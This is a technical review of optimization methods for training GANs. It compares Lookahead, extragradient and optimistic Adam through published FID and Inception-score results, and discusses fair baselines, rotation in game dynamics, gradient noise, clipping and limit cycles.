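Lookahead also has an advantage when rotation is slow. With an effective step size of 0.01, a Lookahead cycle of 31 updates removes about 2.2% of the squared distance. That is about 7% per 100 gradients, compared with about 0.5% for extragradient. This difference supports the argument that one-step extrapolation is too local.

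Lookahead can also handle noise. Chavdarova and colleagues tested it on a noisy game closely related to the one on which extragradient fails. Lookahead with ordinary gradient steps converged with mini-batches of 1, 16 and 64 items. SVRE was the only other method they tested that converged.

### Lookahead on GANs

Chavdarova and colleagues used α = 0.5 in all their GAN experiments. For the main comparison, they chose k = 5 for alternating Adam and k = 5,000 for ExtraAdam, because a less stable base optimizer needs more frequent corrections. Both baselines made five discriminator updates per generator update. The table gives the best FIDs over 500,000 iterations, averaged over five runs.

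| Dataset | Optimizer | No averaging | EMA | EMA of slow weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 21.37 | 16.92 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam with Lookahead | 16.74 | 13.98 | 12.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | ExtraAdam | 18.49 | 15.47 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ExtraAdam with Lookahead | 15.25 | 14.68 | 13.39 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | Adam | 15.63 | 14.16 | – |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | Adam with Lookahead | 14.37 | 13.06 | 12.53 |
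| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | ExtraAdam | 15.48 | 14.15 | – |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | ExtraAdam with Lookahead | 14.53 | 14.13 | 14.09 |
| SVHN | Adam | 7.84 | 6.83 | – |
| SVHN | Adam with Lookahead | 3.87 | 3.28 | 3.21 |
| SVHN | ExtraAdam | 4.08 | 3.22 | – |
| SVHN | ExtraAdam with Lookahead | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

On CIFAR-10, an EMA improves Adam's FID by 4.5 points and Lookahead improves it by 4.6, while switching to ExtraAdam improves it by only 2.9 and takes twice as long per iteration. On ImageNet, ExtraAdam without averaging scores about the same as Adam, while an EMA and Lookahead each improve Adam's score by more than a point. The results are similar on MNIST, where the baselines were stable. Adam and ExtraAdam both score 0.094, an EMA reduces both scores to about 0.03, and Lookahead without an EMA scores 0.053.

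SVHN is the exception, because an EMA improves Adam's FID there by only one point, well within the spread between runs, while ExtraAdam nearly halves it. Chavdarova and colleagues note that an EMA sometimes fails to help Adam because the weights diverge early, and averaging diverged weights doesn't produce a good network. Extrapolation can therefore help by keeping training stable long enough for averaging to work. Lookahead can do this too, and it reduces Adam's FID on SVHN to 3.87.

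With Lookahead and an EMA of the slow weights, extrapolation adds little. Adam then scores better than ExtraAdam on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the two are nearly tied on SVHN. This is the strongest evidence in the study that smoothing over many steps can replace extrapolation. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Lookahead adds a setting to tune and the two Lookahead versions used very different values of k. However, Chavdarova and colleagues report that every k they tried improved on the baseline, so the improvement probably doesn't depend on one particular value.

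Variance reduction also seems to require a lot of computation for the improvement it gives. On CIFAR-10, an EMA improved ExtraAdam's FID from 18.49 to 15.47 without any additional gradients. SVRE, warm-started from a similar ExtraAdam score with a ResNet of the same design, improved FID by less.

Lookahead also made training more stable. The baselines always diverged, while runs with Lookahead diverged only a few times, and later in training. Nesting one Lookahead cycle inside a longer one improved stability further. Chavdarova and colleagues intended the short cycle to reduce noise and the long one to counter rotation. With a large k, scores often improved sharply right after each backward step. They interpret this as evidence of rotation, but averaging out noise could also cause these jumps.

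The best single CIFAR-10 model reached an FID of 12.19 without class labels. BigGAN had reported 14.73 with labels, about 30 times as many parameters, and batches 16 times as large. However, weight averaging without Lookahead had already produced a similar score. Chavdarova and colleagues cite a mean FID of 12.56 from *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, a 2019 study by Yazıcı and colleagues. They leave this result out of their main comparison because the study's model was about 3.5 times as large as theirs and the study didn't use the standard FID procedure.

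### Choosing k from the speed of rotation

In *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games*, Sanyal, Sidahmed and colleagues (2026) replace trial and error with a rule for setting Lookahead's k and α. They prove that Lookahead with exact gradients converges in smooth convex-concave games if α is below 1 − 1/k and the step size is small enough. Their method, Modal Lookahead, estimates how fast the dominant motion rotates, then chooses a k that takes the players through about half a turn and an α that brings them closest to the equilibrium. This gives short cycles when the game is mostly rotation, but long cycles and an α near 1 when it is mostly minimization, which practically turns Lookahead off.

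Sanyal and colleagues tested Modal Lookahead on product-type and quadratic games with 100 weights per player, where it approached the equilibrium faster than extragradient, the optimistic update and Lookahead with a randomly chosen k. They leave GANs to future work.

The rule is hard to apply to GANs. Computing all the rotation speeds is impractical for networks with millions of weights, so the paper suggests estimating only the dominant one. But a GAN may rotate at many speeds at once, and a k that carries one motion through half a turn can carry another through a full turn, in which case the backward step does little to help with the second motion.

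## Whether the gains survive a tuned baseline and an equal budget

Most published GAN experiments favor extrapolation over ordinary Adam. The three readings differ on what would happen if the same experiments were repeated with equal tuning and computation for both optimizers.

### What a fair comparison needs

The momentum coefficient β1 matters most, because it can cancel the extrapolation being tested. At β1 = 0.5, optimistic Adam moves much like ordinary Adam without momentum, so if the two optimizers are compared only at that value, a benefit of removing momentum can look like a benefit of extrapolation. Tuning β1 for Adam alone would also put extragradient at a disadvantage, so the search has to cover both optimizers and include negative values. Mishchenko and colleagues calculated that, on games of the form xᵀBy, extragradient converges fastest with a momentum of about −0.3 in the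 final step, although the gain is small at small step sizes.

Each optimizer's learning rates should also be tuned separately, with the same number of candidates for each optimizer. Picking the best of many noisy runs inflates the score even when all the candidates are equally good. If Inception scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 20 single runs scores 0.19 above the mean on average. Averaging five runs per candidate reduces this bias to 0.08, and rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds removes it. The search should include the ratio and order of the updates, since alternating updates at 1:1 take no more compute than simultaneous ones.

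An equal budget means an equal number of gradient evaluations rather than updates. This count only approximates the computation used, because the generator's gradient has to pass back through the discriminator and a gradient penalty requires a second differentiation. Running time captures these differences but depends on hardware and code, so a good test reports both gradient evaluations and running time.

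Weight averaging should be on for every optimizer or for none. Several seeds are also necessary. With five runs per optimizer and a standard deviation of 0.1, mean Inception scores have to differ by about 0.15 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The test should use a current architecture, because newer networks may already include damping that older ones lacked.

### The tally

The table covers comparisons in which extrapolation is the main difference between the optimizers, so it excludes Optimistic Adagrad. The baseline is the best ordinary Adam in the same experiment, and all scores are without weight averaging. Positive differences favor extrapolation, so a positive FID difference means that extrapolation had the lower FID. Small differences that run-to-run variation could explain count as ties. The table gives the number of runs where it is known.

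| Study and data | Network and optimizer | Tuning | Budget unit, runs | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues, DNA | small convolutional, optimistic Adam | learning rate, update ratio | epochs, 50 per setting | plotted only | no plain Adam |
| Daskalakis and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | convolutional, optimistic Adam | update ratio, rest copied | epochs, 35 | plotted only | win |
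| Gidel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | DCGAN with WGAN, ExtraAdam | learning rates, β1 = 0.5 | generator updates, 5 | IS +0.33 | win |
| same | same, PastExtraAdam | same | same | IS −0.07 | tie |
| same | same, optimistic Adam | same | same | IS −0.31 | loss |
| same | DCGAN with WGAN-GP, ExtraAdam | same | same | IS −0.03 | tie |
| same | same, PastExtraAdam | same | same | IS +0.02 | tie |
| same | ResNet with WGAN-GP, ExtraAdam | same | same | IS +0.33, FID +2.2 | win |
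| same | same, PastExtraAdam | same | same | IS +0.27, FID +1.7 | win |
| same | same, optimistic Adam | same | same | IS +0.41, FID +2.8 | win |
| Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 16 normals | fully connected, two-gradient Adam | shared rate from a grid search | iterations | judged by eye | win |
| Mertikopoulos and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | DCGAN, two-gradient Adam | shared rate, β1 = 0 | iterations, 8 | better IS and FID | win |
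| Mertikopoulos and colleagues, CelebA | DCGAN, two-gradient Adam | shared rate, β1 = 0 | iterations | judged by eye | win |
| Mishchenko and colleagues, 4 normals | fully connected, extragradient | one shared step size | iterations | nearly none | no plain Adam |
| Mishchenko and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | fully connected, ExtraAdam | three shared pairs of rates, β1 = 0.5 | gradients, 3 | slower | loss |
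| SVRE study, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, ExtraAdam | update ratio 5:1 | best score reached | FID +3.1 | win |
| SVRE study, SVHN | ResNet, ExtraAdam | update ratio 5:1 | best score reached | FID +0.5 | win |
| Chavdarova and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, ExtraAdam | update ratio 5:1 | iterations, 5 | FID +2.9 | win |
| Chavdarova and colleagues, ImageNet | ExtraAdam | update ratio 5:1 | iterations, 5 | FID +0.15 | tie |
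| Chavdarova and colleagues, SVHN | ExtraAdam | update ratio 5:1 | iterations, 5 | FID +3.8 | win |
| Chavdarova and colleagues, MNIST | ExtraAdam | update ratio 5:1 | iterations | none | tie |
| Feng and colleagues, CelebA | self-attention GAN, optimistic Adam | β1, for Adam only | updates | not ahead in FID | tie or loss |
| Feng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | convolutional, optimistic Adam | β1, for Adam only | updates | not ahead | tie or loss |

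Extrapolation wins 12 of the 21 comparisons that include ordinary Adam, ties five, and loses two. In the other two, from Feng and colleagues, it fails to beat the best Adam. None of the 21 meets every condition of a fair test, so they leave open whether extrapolation would win one. No study searched β1 for both optimizers. The newest network in the table is the self-attention GAN, from 2018.

The rows are not independent votes either. Gidel and colleagues supply eight of them, and the three ResNet wins share the same baseline runs.

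Mishchenko and colleagues' experiment on four normal distributions has no Adam baseline, but it is informative because they were testing their own version of extragradient. They compared it with ordinary gradient steps from the same seed, at a step size close to the largest one that rarely diverged. The two methods produced almost the same results, although extragradient computed twice as many gradients. Mertikopoulos and colleagues had seen a large improvement from extragradient's additional step with 16 normal distributions and adaptive step sizes. Since the runs with four distributions were unstable, this disagreement is weak evidence in either direction.

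### Recounting by gradient budget

The extrapolating optimizer beat the best Adam baseline more often when it computed more gradients. In ten of the 21 comparisons, it computed twice as many gradients per iteration as the baseline, and it did better in eight and tied in two. In another ten, it computed no more gradients than the baseline and did better in only three, all of them in the ResNet experiment of Gidel and colleagues.

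The remaining comparison, optimistic Adam on CIFAR-10, has an ambiguous budget because Daskalakis and colleagues counted epochs. If the discriminator sees each real image once per epoch, 30 epochs contain about 23,400 discriminator updates. Optimistic Adam, with one discriminator update per generator update (1:1), then makes as many generator updates, while Adam at 5:1 makes only about 4,700. Optimistic Adam therefore makes five times as many generator updates and computes two thirds more gradients in total, which could partly explain its faster start. Adam at 1:1 had the same budget as optimistic Adam and did poorly, but it used a learning rate and β1 that nobody had tuned for that ratio.

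However, extra computation doesn't necessarily explain the eight wins that used twice the compute. In at least three of them, Adam's training had deteriorated by the end, so more updates would probably not have raised its best score.

Gidel and colleagues could also have used the additional gradients to give Adam larger mini-batches. They used batches of 64 for every optimizer, but ExtraAdam draws two batches per update and so uses 128 real images. They report no results for Adam with batches of 128. This baseline would separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of using more data per update, which matters because larger batches improved BigGAN considerably.

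Over 500,000 generator updates, ExtraAdam computed two million gradients, SimAdam one million and AltAdam5 three million, counting each network's gradients separately. On the ResNet, ExtraAdam beat its strongest baseline, AltAdam5, with a third fewer gradients. On the original WGAN, it beat SimAdam with twice as many, and the two have yet to be compared there using the same number of gradients.

There is an exactly matched comparison for the one-gradient methods. PastExtraAdam and optimistic Adam computed as many gradients as SimAdam, and according to the published settings, all three used the same learning rates, β1, β2 and batch size. The table shows how far each was ahead of SimAdam, first without averaging and then with each optimizer's best form of averaging.

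| Setup | PastExtraAdam, unaveraged | PastExtraAdam, best averaging | Optimistic Adam, unaveraged | Optimistic Adam, best averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, WGAN, IS | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| DCGAN, WGAN-GP, IS | +0.27 | +0.26 | not reported | not reported |
| ResNet, WGAN-GP, IS | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.47 | +0.50 |
| ResNet, WGAN-GP, FID | +3.8 | +4.0 | +4.9 | +5.0 |

This is the best available evidence that one-gradient extrapolation can help without extra computation. The extrapolation helped in both networks with the gradient penalty and in neither case with weight clipping. Averaging hardly changed the differences, but SimAdam's averaged Inception score on the ResNet varied too much between runs for PastExtraAdam's lead there to be reliable.

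Stronger baselines than SimAdam were available for the same compute. Alternating updates at a 1:1 ratio use no more compute and stop the outward spiral on the product game, but Gidel and colleagues report image results for alternating Adam only at 5:1. Setting β1 to zero would also have added no compute, and optimistic Adam's lead on the ResNet may roughly indicate how much Adam would have gained from that change.

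### How averaging and β1 change the verdicts

The tally uses unaveraged scores, but an experimenter who wants the best generator would use averaging wherever it helps. When each optimizer uses the form of averaging that suits it best, Gidel and colleagues' eight results change from four wins, three ties and one loss to four wins, one tie and three losses. The two new losses come from the DCGAN with WGAN-GP, where AltAdam5 benefits most from averaging. On the ResNet, PastExtraAdam loses its lead over AltAdam5 in Inception score but is still about two points ahead in FID.

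Correcting only for averaging is unfair to extrapolation, though, because AltAdam5 computed 50% more gradients than ExtraAdam and three times as many as PastExtraAdam. An equal budget might reverse the comparisons that extrapolation loses after this correction. On the ResNet, ExtraAdam's lead grows when both sides use averaging, from 0.33 to 0.46 in Inception score and from 2.2 to 3.1 points in FID.

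In the Lookahead experiments, using an exponential moving average for both optimizers shrinks ExtraAdam's lead on CIFAR-10 from 2.9 to about 1.5 points. With the same averaging, the two are practically equal on ImageNet, while ExtraAdam keeps a lead of 3.6 points on SVHN.

The choice of β1 also changes the outcome. Optimistic Adam beat ordinary Adam in both of Feng and colleagues' comparisons as long as β1 was zero or positive. If they had not tried negative values, the tally would be 14 wins instead of 12.

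The effect of a search over β1 on the other results is harder to judge. Lowering β1 from 0.5 to zero raised Feng and colleagues' Inception scores on CIFAR-10 by 1.9 to 2.9 points, several times the largest ResNet gain from extrapolation. But their baseline started much lower, so the same change would probably have helped a stronger baseline less. Mertikopoulos and colleagues still found an advantage for the additional step at β1 = 0, so momentum can't explain every improvement, but it could explain the ResNet gains at β1 = 0.5.

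### How much baselines vary between studies

Two optimizers' scores can be meaningfully compared only when the same study ran both. The ResNet baselines of Gidel and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues use the same β1 and β2, but their Inception scores on CIFAR-10 differ by 3.35 points. That difference is about seven times the largest gain from extrapolation for either network in the matched comparison above.

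Differences within a study can replicate much better. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, ExtraAdam improved on Adam's FID by two to three points in experiments by Gidel and colleagues and by Chavdarova and colleagues, and by a similar amount in the SVRE study.

These replications are useful because the later studies ran ExtraAdam as a baseline for another method, so there was no incentive to make it look good. They are not fully independent, since Gidel and Lacoste-Julien worked on both the ExtraAdam paper and the SVRE study. They also share the main gaps of the original comparison. The replications show that ExtraAdam can reliably beat one common Adam setup at an equal number of updates, but they don't compare it with an Adam whose β1 has been tuned.

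Gidel and colleagues also compared their scores with an earlier record set by Miyato and colleagues in 2018, an Inception score of 8.2 and an FID of 21.7. That work used spectral normalization, another way of limiting the discriminator's slope. The AltAdam5 baseline matches the FID, which suggests it was reasonably strong. Without averaging, none of Gidel and colleagues' optimizers reaches the Inception score of 8.2. ExtraAdam exceeds it only with uniform averaging, which brings its score to 8.47, so extrapolation alone did not set the new record for that measure.

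Small leads also deserve caution because tuning largely evened out the GAN variants in the comparison that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites.

### Whether easier tuning is an advantage in itself

Proponents can reply that a fully tuned baseline is an unrealistic standard, because an optimizer that needs less tuning is useful even if its best score is no higher. Gidel and colleagues add that the time saved could be used to tune other settings, such as regularization.

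The value of robustness depends on how much searching it saves. Suppose each update of ExtraAdam takes twice as long as one of Adam. If ExtraAdam works at the first learning rate and Adam needs two attempts, both take the same total time. If Adam needs five attempts, it takes two and a half times as long as ExtraAdam. Once someone has found good settings, however, every later run takes twice as long with ExtraAdam, so robustness is most valuable for new datasets and architectures.

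The learning-rate sweep behind this argument covers only the DCGAN with WGAN-GP. Gidel and colleagues plotted scores against generator updates, which they acknowledge slightly favors AltAdam5 because each of its updates takes more computation. AltAdam5 was still the more sensitive method to learning rate, but testing the reply properly would require repeating the sweep with averaging on for both methods.

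Mishchenko and colleagues' published learning-rate sweeps on Fashion-MNIST are too narrow to settle whether ExtraAdam outperforms a tuned Adam for the same number of gradient computations. They tested both optimizers with the same three combinations of learning rates for the two networks, using only 0.0001 and 0.00005. ExtraAdam was slower when compared by number of gradient computations. Gidel and colleagues found ExtraAdam faster by running time in a DCGAN experiment, but they used a learning rate of 0.0005 for ExtraAdam and 0.0001 for Adam.

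These two results are compatible. When training is stable and progress is roughly proportional to the learning rate, an optimizer that uses twice as much computation per update needs twice the learning rate to make the same progress on an equal budget. ExtraAdam's learning rate was no higher than Adam's in the Fashion-MNIST test, but it was five times Adam's in the DCGAN experiment and 2.5 times Adam's on the ResNet, both above the required factor of two. The rates appear to come from a coarse grid, so these ratios are approximate.

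Whether extragradient can take larger steps depends on the game. Mishchenko and colleagues point out that its look-ahead is useful only for step sizes below 1/L, where L is the maximum rate at which the gradient can change, and that extragradient therefore uses smaller steps than gradient descent. On a single curved loss, gradient descent is stable for step sizes up to 2/L and extragradient only up to 1/L.

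In a two-player game, adding rotation reverses this order. Let r be the strength of the pull towards the equilibrium and s the speed of rotation around it. Simultaneous gradient steps are stable for η < 2r/(r² + s²), and extragradient is stable when

|1 − ηλ + η²λ²| < 1, with λ = r + is.

Both methods have the same step-size limit when the rotation s equals the pull r. Extragradient tolerates larger steps when s is greater than r, and its limit is twice as high when s is about 2.6 times r. In this model, a higher learning rate can make up for the additional gradient computation only in strongly rotating games. Adam's scaling, momentum and mini-batch noise change the exact thresholds, but the calculation explains why robustness to the learning rate may appear in one GAN and not in another.

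Extragradient can also stop converging after a very small increase in step size. Luo, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *RAMPAGE*, tested it on three synthetic problems and two versions of logistic regression on a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples. In one version, which gives more weight to difficult samples, extragradient converged at a step size of 1.09 but not at 1.10. In the other, which adds adversarial perturbations to the inputs, it converged at 1.41 but not at 1.42. These experiments have no deep networks and no Adam baseline, so they don't count toward the tally.

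Luo and colleagues attribute this instability partly to extragradient's use of a single look-ahead point. Their alternative, RAMPAGE+, picks two random points that lie symmetrically around extragradient's trial point and averages their gradients:

yₜ = θₜ − 2ηuF(θₜ) and y′ₜ = θₜ − 2η(1 − u)F(θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/2)(F(yₜ) + F(y′ₜ)),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. On the product game the two gradients average to exactly the one extragradient uses, so the methods take identical steps. Any advantage has to come from gradients that change nonlinearly along the look-ahead path.

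RAMPAGE+ converged at step sizes 6% to 26% larger than extragradient's stable values on the synthetic problems. On the two regression problems, it converged at step sizes of 2.0 and 2.23, which are 83% and 58% larger. But Luo and colleagues compare the methods by iteration, and RAMPAGE+ needs three gradients per update while extragradient needs two. If progress is proportional to step size, RAMPAGE+ makes about 22% and 5% more progress per gradient than extragradient on the regression problems, and less on all the synthetic ones.

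## Whether rotation is what limits trained networks

Extrapolation counters only rotation, so it does little for a GAN whose main difficulty is noisy mini-batches, a poor stationary point or a loss that doesn't reflect image quality. The dispute over these optimizers is therefore partly about whether the parameters of deep networks rotate during training and how much that rotation hinders training.

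### How to measure rotation

Close to a stationary point ω*, where the joint gradient F is zero, F is approximately linear:

F(ω) ≈ J(ω − ω*).

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the weights of both networks. Its diagonal blocks contain the curvature of each network's loss with respect to its own weights. The off-diagonal blocks describe how each network's gradient changes when the other network's weights change.

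In each eigenvalue of J, the real part gives the pull and the imaginary part gives the rotation. With very small steps, the component of the motion with eigenvalue r + si shrinks as e⁻ʳᵗ and turns through an angle st by time t. The product game has eigenvalues ±i, so its motion is pure rotation. A single network minimizing one loss has a symmetric Jacobian, whose eigenvalues are all real, so it can't rotate around a minimum.

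As s grows relative to r, extragradient's advantage in usable step size grows too.

For a deep network, J is too large to store, but software can multiply it by a vector without storing it, so an iterative method can find the eigenvalues of largest magnitude. This method doesn't find the small eigenvalues, which belong to the slow motions that determine how long training takes at a given step size.

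Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, added the path-angle plot, a test that takes less compute because it requires only gradients. They draw a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones and extend it slightly. At each point on the line, they compute the cosine of the angle between the line and the direction of a joint gradient step. If the steps only pull the weights toward the solution, the cosine is 1 before the solution and −1 beyond it. If the steps only rotate the weights around the solution, the cosine is near zero except for a bump close to the solution.

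The bump appears because the final weights are never exactly at the stationary point. Suppose the line misses the equilibrium of the product game by d. At distance x along the line from the closest point, the absolute value of the cosine is d/√(x² + d²), which is 1 at the closest point and about 0.1 at x = 10d. A game with pull and rotation produces both a sign change and a bump.

### Rotation in trained GANs

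Berard and colleagues used the non-saturating loss and WGAN-GP on three datasets. The smallest had 10,000 points from a mixture of two one-dimensional normal distributions, which they modeled with one-hidden-layer networks. They used a DCGAN for MNIST and a ResNet for CIFAR-10. They took their measurements at the best-performing weights.

Every path-angle plot had a bump, and almost all the models had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. The complex eigenvalues clustered near the imaginary axis with the non-saturating loss, which means weak attraction to the stationary point. They spread towards larger real parts with WGAN-GP. Berard and colleagues suggest this difference could explain why WGAN-GP performed slightly better. If so, the loss can supply some of the damping that extrapolation is meant to provide, as defenders of ordinary Adam argue.

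The experiment on a mixture of normals gives the clearest evidence that rotation can hold training back. Each gradient used all 10,000 points, so there was no mini-batch noise. Extragradient made the gradient small, while under ordinary gradient descent its size kept fluctuating widely. Near a stable stationary point, ordinary gradient descent would also converge with small enough steps, so the result concerns the step sizes that training can use rather than the solutions it can reach.

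The evidence from images is weaker. Adam and ExtraAdam produced very similar measurements, and ExtraAdam had only slightly better Inception scores. The MNIST comparison also changed the momentum coefficient, from 0.5 for Adam to 0.9 for ExtraAdam. Adam sometimes ended at unstable points, where some eigenvalues have negative real parts, but Berard and colleagues found that an unstable point could produce images about as good as those from a stable one.

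Evidence of rotation doesn't by itself favor extrapolation over ordinary Adam with low momentum. The theory of Feng and colleagues also assumes rotation, meaning that at least one eigenvalue has a larger imaginary part than real part. They argue that in a typical zero-sum game, the interaction between the players should outweigh each player's own curvature, since otherwise the players would mostly be minimizing separate losses. The measured spectra make this assumption more plausible for GANs.

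### Good generators away from an equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium, even a local one, neither network's loss can curve downwards in any direction of its weights. Berard and colleagues tested for this by computing the largest eigenvalues, in magnitude, of the Hessian of each network's loss with respect to its own weights. The generator's Hessian always had significant negative eigenvalues, so the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss. The discriminator was also at a saddle point when trained with the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10. The generators scored well even though the networks weren't at a Nash equilibrium.

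A small game shows how such a point can be stable. Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, let x minimize and y maximize

x² + 10xy + y².

At the origin, y has the worst possible value for its player, because y² grows in both directions. If x stays fixed, gradient steps send y to infinity. But when both players move, with step sizes of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y, they converge to the origin. Whenever y moves away, x responds through the term 10xy, and y can then improve its player's objective by moving back. The squared distance to the origin shrinks by about 7% per step on average.

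This stability depends on each player's step size. The squared distance grows by about 9% per step when both players use 0.03, and by about 25% when x uses 0.01 and y uses 0.09.

Extragradient also converges to the origin when both step sizes are 0.03, with the squared distance to the origin shrinking by about 8% per update. Extrapolation can therefore keep two players at a point that is not an equilibrium, so a GAN that improves with extrapolation isn't necessarily closer to an equilibrium. This undermines the usual theoretical argument for extrapolation, but not the practical claim that it stabilizes training.

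### Simultaneous training as a regularizer

Schäfer and colleagues go further and argue that this kind of stability is why GANs produce good images. According to the usual explanation, a well-trained discriminator measures how far the generated data are from the real data, and the generator reduces that distance. They raise two objections:

- An unconstrained discriminator can learn to pick out the finite set of real images. It can then become nearly perfect against any generator, so its loss can't distinguish good generators from bad ones.
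- Limiting the discriminator's slope avoids this, but requires a measure of how different two images are. The usual measure, distance between pixel values, matches human vision poorly. In one of their examples, the pair of pictures with the largest pixel distance differed only by a warp too small to see.

Their alternative is implicit competitive regularization, the extra stability that comes from training both networks together. They propose that joint training stabilizes generators whose flaws the discriminator is slow to learn, and they assume those flaws tend to be hard for people to see.

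To test this, they trained a GAN on MNIST for 9,000 iterations, until it produced good digits, and then continued in two ways. When they trained only the discriminator, its loss soon fell almost to zero. When they trained both networks, the losses stayed fairly stable over the same number of iterations, although they would eventually have diverged. The discriminator trained alone had also become fragile, since a few generator updates quickly raised its loss.

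In a second experiment, Schäfer and colleagues stopped CIFAR-10 training at different times to obtain generators of different quality, then trained a new discriminator against each one to see how fast it learned. All the discriminators eventually became nearly perfect, but they learned more slowly against generators with better Inception scores.

These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. The MNIST experiment shows that the good generator was far from an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that joint training made the generator good. The CIFAR-10 result also has a simpler explanation: better fakes should be harder to detect regardless of how the generator was trained.

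The MNIST result shows a problem with using exploitability to judge GANs. A discriminator that continued to train beat a good generator almost completely, so this generator would look highly exploitable. A generator can therefore produce good images while far from an equilibrium. If Schäfer and colleagues are right, the most useful thing an optimizer can do is keep training near good generators for longer. Extrapolation could do this, but so could Lookahead or a gradient penalty.

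Schäfer and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect with competitive gradient descent (CGD), in which each player chooses its step by anticipating the other's simultaneous step. CGD uses the mixed second derivatives of the loss, which measure how one player's move changes the other's gradient. On the product game, a CGD step is exactly the implicit step that extragradient approximates, although the two methods' inventors explain them differently.

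On CIFAR-10, an adaptive version of CGD reached the best Inception score with the WGAN loss and no explicit regularization, around 10% higher than Adam with WGAN-GP. This supports looking ahead, but doesn't show that it helps for the same amount of computation. Each CGD update approximately solves a system of equations, and the method was much slower than Adam with spectral normalization when Schäfer and colleagues measured computation by counting gradients and second-derivative products.

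### What noise does to an optimistic step

An obvious objection to the optimistic update is that it amplifies mini-batch noise. Suppose each gradient has independent noise with variance σ². The optimistic step uses 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, whose noise has variance

4σ² + σ² = 5σ².

The noise in the step therefore has five times the variance of the noise in an ordinary one. It can also be much larger than the change that the update is meant to predict. In the product game at η = 0.01, if the noise is as large as the gradient itself, the noise in gₜ − gₜ₋₁ is about 140 times as large as the true difference.

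However, most of this extra noise cancels in the next step, which subtracts the gradient that the current step counted twice. Over T steps, starting with g₀ = 0, the sum telescopes:

Σ(2gₜ − gₜ₋₁) = Σgₜ + g_T.

For the same sequence of gradients, the total displacement under optimistic descent equals that of plain descent plus one extra gradient. After T steps, its noise has variance (T + 3)σ², compared with Tσ² for plain descent. That is 3% more after 100 steps, whereas 100 independent steps with the fivefold variance would give 500σ². The total is smaller because the corrections in successive steps largely cancel, so optimism makes the weights jitter by about one gradient step without making them drift much further. The same cancellation applies to OAdam's scaled steps at a constant learning rate.

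Noise is the more serious difficulty, because it limits how much extrapolation can achieve. On the product game, extragradient or the optimistic update reduces the squared distance to equilibrium, D², by about η²D² per update, while noise of total variance σ² adds about η²σ². These balance at D² = σ², so a smaller step size doesn't bring the players closer to equilibrium. If the game also has a pull of strength r toward equilibrium that dominates at small steps, the balance is near D² = ησ²/(2r), which shrinks with the step size.

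A longer trial step improves this balance. With a trial step of 0.1 and an update step of 0.01, the double-step-size method settles at about 5% of σ². Weight averaging also helps, because the players keep circling the equilibrium as noise moves them. These calculations support combining extrapolation with averaging or larger mini-batches. Noise that grows with the weights can do even more harm, and it makes extragradient diverge in the counterexample in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*.

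### Heavy-tailed gradients

Variance alone can understate the problem if a few mini-batches produce extremely large gradients. In *Clipped Stochastic Methods for Variational Inequalities with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Gorbunov, Danilova and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern, called heavy-tailed noise, in a WGAN-GP with a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They kept the initial weights fixed, drew 1,000 mini-batches and measured how far each gradient was from the true one. Very large errors were more common than under a normal distribution, sometimes much more common. StyleGAN2, a larger face generator, also had heavy-tailed gradients, especially in its discriminator.

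Gorbunov and colleagues trained with gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold λ to length λ. They also tried clipping each coordinate separately. They tuned the learning rate for every method and the threshold for the clipped ones. After 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the best clipped run reached an FID of 19.65, compared with 67.37 for ordinary gradient steps. Clipped methods also beat unclipped extragradient.

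When trained on 128 × 128 pixel faces with ordinary gradient steps, StyleGAN2 produced only noise, and its FID stayed around 320. With clipping, it learned to produce recognizable faces and reached an FID of 72.68, still clearly worse than it can achieve with Adam.

Clipping doesn't make the players spiral inwards on the product game, so its benefit probably comes from controlling large gradients rather than removing rotation. Clipping improved FID by about 48 points, far more than the two to three points by which ExtraAdam beat Adam on CIFAR-10 ResNets. For optimizers without adaptive step sizes, large gradients seem to be a much bigger obstacle than rotation.

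This evidence is less informative about Adam, which already limits the effect of large gradients by scaling its steps. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest that this scaling is one reason Adam works well on GANs, and they don't claim to outperform it. OAdam and ExtraAdam use the same scaling, so heavy-tailed gradient noise can explain why all three beat unscaled methods, but rotation could still account for differences among them.

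### Cycles that extragradient cannot escape

Extrapolation can also fail to stop the rotation it was designed to stop. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study ordinary gradient steps, extragradient and the optimistic update with step sizes that decrease towards zero. They include versions with alternating updates or several discriminator updates per generator update. Mertikopoulos had previously led the study that favored the two-gradient version of Adam.

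Their argument starts from the fact that a trial step of size η changes the gradient by an amount at most proportional to η. As η approaches zero, this correction disappears, and all these methods follow the path that infinitely small gradient steps would take. If that path leads to an attracting cycle, methods that start nearby converge to the cycle with high probability, and the cycle need not contain any stationary point. The product game is a special case because its orbits neither attract nor repel, so even a tiny correction determines whether the players spiral inwards.

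Their first example adds a small term to the product game. One player chooses x to minimize and the other chooses y to maximize

xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

The added term changes the squared distance from the origin at a rate of 2ε(y² − y⁴). Averaged over a circle of radius R, this rate is ε(R² − ¾R⁴), which is positive when R² is below 4/3 and negative when it is above. The players therefore approach a cycle with a radius of about 1.15, whether they start inside or outside it, and extragradient with decreasing step sizes does the same.

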